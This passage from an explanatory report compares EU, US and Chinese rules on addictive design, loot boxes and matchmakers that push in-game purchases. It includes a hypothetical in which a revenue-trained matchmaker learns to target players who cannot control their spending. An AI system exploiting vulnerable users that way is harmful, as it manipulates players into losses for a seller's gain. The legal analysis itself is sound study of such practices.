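The authority doesn't have to prove that the company wanted to distort behavior, because the effect is enough. But even a large preference shift without significant harm is legal under this article. Article 5(1)(b) bans exploiting weaknesses due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation, again only where there is significant harm.

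### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

On November 11, 2026, the Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act to replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, the EU's general law against misleading and aggressive selling. The European Parliament and the member states must still agree on a text. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the new rules would apply 12 months after the act enters into force, and the Commission could fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide turnover in large cross-border cases.

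Fernandes and Palumbo (2026) point out in *From Buzzword to Legal Category* that the proposed Digital Fairness Act and the KIDS Act, another proposal from the same autumn, are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions. Article 17 of the Digital Fairness Act covers features that encourage compulsive or excessive use, such as autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling and rewards for daily streaks. Companies could keep these features but would have to let users switch them off.

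The Commission considered having such features off by default for everyone. *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) reports that the Commission rejected this option partly over concerns about disrupting business models and the consumer experience. Domínguez de Olazábal works for European Digital Rights, a campaign group that wanted stricter rules. The default will probably determine how much Article 17 achieves, because when Meta let people hide like counts but left the option off by default, under 1% turned it on.

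Even a user who switched off every feature on that list could get the same selections as before. Autoplay starts the next video, but the recommender chooses it. Article 17 might cover a ranking system that encourages excessive use, and the Commission might add features to the list later.

The technology policy think tank ITIF (2026) objects that "addictive design" is a made-up category, because social media addiction isn't a recognized disorder and the Commission has no clinical evidence that these features cause addiction. It adds that defining addictive features by "compulsive" or "excessive" use raises the question of whether books and television are addictive too. Allcott and colleagues measured unwanted use without a diagnosis, by letting people set their own time limits, so the lack of one isn't decisive. But the objection about scope is fair, and a regulator would need a standard such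 as unwanted use to distinguish a compulsive feed from an enjoyable one.

The proposal's change to the definition of "transactional decision" could matter more for matchmakers. Under consumer law, a practice is unfair if it misleads people into such a decision, which most people would take to mean a purchase. The proposal makes clear that continuing to use a service also counts. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a reading that had already emerged under the existing directive. A matchmaker that deceived people into playing on could then break the law even if they never bought anything.

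The rules for games restrict what a company sells. Minors couldn't buy loot boxes, which are paid packs of random items, or anything that helps them win or progress. Adults could still buy loot boxes, but games would have to display the odds and let players turn the boxes off. A company that knows a player is 15 couldn't sell them a stronger rifle, whoever their opponents were. It could still use its matchmaker to promote a cosmetic rifle skin to them.

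The draft's reach depends on which games count as aimed at minors. Petrov (2026), in *EU Digital Fairness Act and Games*, reports that industry groups read the draft as covering every game with an age rating below 18. They call the proposal "unworkable, unjustified and disproportionate", while the European consumer organization BEUC welcomes it.

### American enforcement and trials

The United States has no general federal law on selection policies. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) instead uses its power against unfair or deceptive practices. In 2022, Epic Games, the maker of Fortnite, agreed to pay $245 million over allegations that confusing buttons had led players into unwanted purchases. In January 2025, the publisher of Genshin Impact agreed to pay $20 million and to stop selling loot boxes to players under 16 without a parent's consent. The FTC had accused it of misleading players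 about the odds and cost of winning prizes, and of violating children's privacy. Both cases concerned data collection or how games present and charge for items, and neither challenged a matchmaker.

Two state laws from 2024, California's SB 976 and New York's SAFE for Kids Act, regulate selection directly by prohibiting "addictive feeds" for minors unless a parent consents. Broadly, such a feed ranks or recommends posts using information about the user or the user's device, with exceptions such as posts the user searched for. The state doesn't have to show that the feed harmed or changed a child, which makes the laws easier to enforce. But the definition also covers personalized feeds that are good for a child, and it leaves out compulsive feeds that are the same for everyone.

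A technology trade group challenged California's law on free-speech grounds. In September 2025, a federal appeals court let most of it stand but blocked a requirement to hide like counts by default. New York's restrictions depend on detailed rules from its attorney general, who published a draft the same month.

Families, school districts and states have also sued platforms over addictive design. Section 230, a 1996 law, protects platforms from most liability for what their users post, so these lawsuits focus on the companies' own design choices. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in the case of a young woman who said she had become addicted as a child, and awarded her $6 million. The same month, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for violating the state's consumer-protection law in a case about children's safety.

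The Los Angeles verdict shows that a jury can hold companies responsible for a design that keeps people using a product. It doesn't separate the effect of the recommender from that of other features, such as notifications and endless scrolling, and it doesn't bind juries in other cases.

### Thirteen patents and the buyer's rights

King, Delfabbro and colleagues (2019) note in *Unfair play* that American courts had consistently rejected lawsuits that treated in-game purchases as gambling, except in a recent case about a casino game. They therefore asked whether ordinary consumer law would protect players better.

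The researchers searched Google Patents for documents containing both "microtransaction" and "game", which produced 429 results. They removed patents on topics such as payment security and those that closely resembled others, leaving 13, including Activision's matchmaking patent. They then compared the terms of use of the four companies behind these patents, and of the ten game companies with the highest revenue, with the guarantees that Australian law gives consumers.

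Twelve of the patents describe systems that use data about players to tailor offers. One adjusts an item's price based on the player's experience and progress in the game. Another sorts players by how much they are likely to pay, and shows offers that similar players accepted to those who have never bought anything. In a third, the odds of winning a mystery prize can depend on what the player has paid before.

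The terms of use make sales final except for billing errors and treat items as licenses that the company can withdraw at any time. Australian law requires goods to be of acceptable quality, but King and colleagues found this hard to apply to virtual items because no recognized standard exists for them. A player might get a refund for a purchase they never authorized, but would struggle to get one for a virtual rifle that disappointed them.

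However, a company can't remove legal rights just by denying them in its terms. An Australian court ordered Valve, which runs the game store Steam, to pay $3 million for misleading customers about their rights, including by telling them they could never get refunds. Buyers may therefore have more protection than the terms collected by King and colleagues suggest.

King and colleagues conclude that some of the systems could be considered unfair or exploitative. They studied designs rather than games in use, and they acknowledge that companies keep many designs secret by not patenting them.

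### A matchmaker with a hidden purpose

Suppose a game sells a rifle for $5. Its matchmaker matches players who like sniping with experts who own the rifle, then gives buyers the maps where the rifle works best. The company tells players only that it looks for "good matches". The table shows how the main rules would apply.

| Rule | Does it cover the matchmaker? | What a regulator would have to prove |
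|---|---|---|
| EU Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | Yes | The company hid or misrepresented something important, in a way likely to change an average player's decision |
| Digital Fairness Act, Article 10 (proposed) | Yes, if matchmaking is part of the "interface" | The design is likely to deceive or manipulate players, or otherwise distort their spending |
| DSA rules on recommender systems | Probably not, since they concern information shown to users | – |
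| AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | Only if the matchmaker counts as AI | Manipulation or deception, a changed decision, and likely significant harm |
| China, Article 8 | Unclear | The model leads players to addiction or excessive consumption |
| China, Article 16 | Unclear | The company didn't publicize the matchmaker's purpose |
| US ban on deceptive practices | Yes | Players were likely to be misled about something that matters to their choices |
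| California and New York feed laws | No, since an opponent isn't a post | – |

The company is most exposed under the EU directive, which is already in force. Under Article 7, failing to reveal the commercial intent of a practice is misleading if the intent isn't obvious and the omission is likely to affect a decision. Players have no reason to think that the choice of an opponent is an advertisement, as they would with a shop window.

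Giving a buyer only favorable maps is an even clearer problem, because the buyer will overestimate the rifle and could make a second purchase as a result. The company could reply that each match was real and that it never promised a random selection of maps. This defense would be weak if the company had described its matches as fair or random, and stronger if it had said nothing about maps.

The AI Act is a less promising route. A matchmaker that follows a fixed formula written by its engineers might not count as AI, although one that learns from purchases probably would. A $5 purchase is also hard to describe as significant harm. The case would be stronger if the system had learned to find people who couldn't control their spending and had cost some of them thousands of dollars.

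The regulator might also struggle to challenge a system that targets players after a run of defeats. The Digital Fairness Act would recognize vulnerability caused by a person's circumstances only if these are "of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment", a standard that five losses in a row would rarely meet.

To prove any of this, a regulator would need the company's records, which might show that engineers had added item data to the matchmaker to increase sales. If the engineers had only trained it to maximize revenue, and that training had produced these pairings, the records would contain no instruction to make them. The regulator would then have to rely on the training objective and the company's test results.

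EU consumer law requires only a likely effect on decisions, so the regulator wouldn't have to prove that sales rose. Evidence that they did would still help. Suppose 2.0% of players buy the rifle under ordinary matchmaking and 2.2% under the hidden system. A randomized comparison would need about 81,000 players in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The publisher of a large game could run that test in a few days, and may have done so before launch.

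The company could remove much of its legal risk by telling players clearly, before they buy, that it uses matches to promote items and picks maps that suit recent purchases. Many players would object, and some would leave, but the matchmaker could keep choosing the same opponents. Among the rules in the table, China's Article 8 is the least likely to permit this even with disclosure, because it prohibits models that lead people to spend too much.
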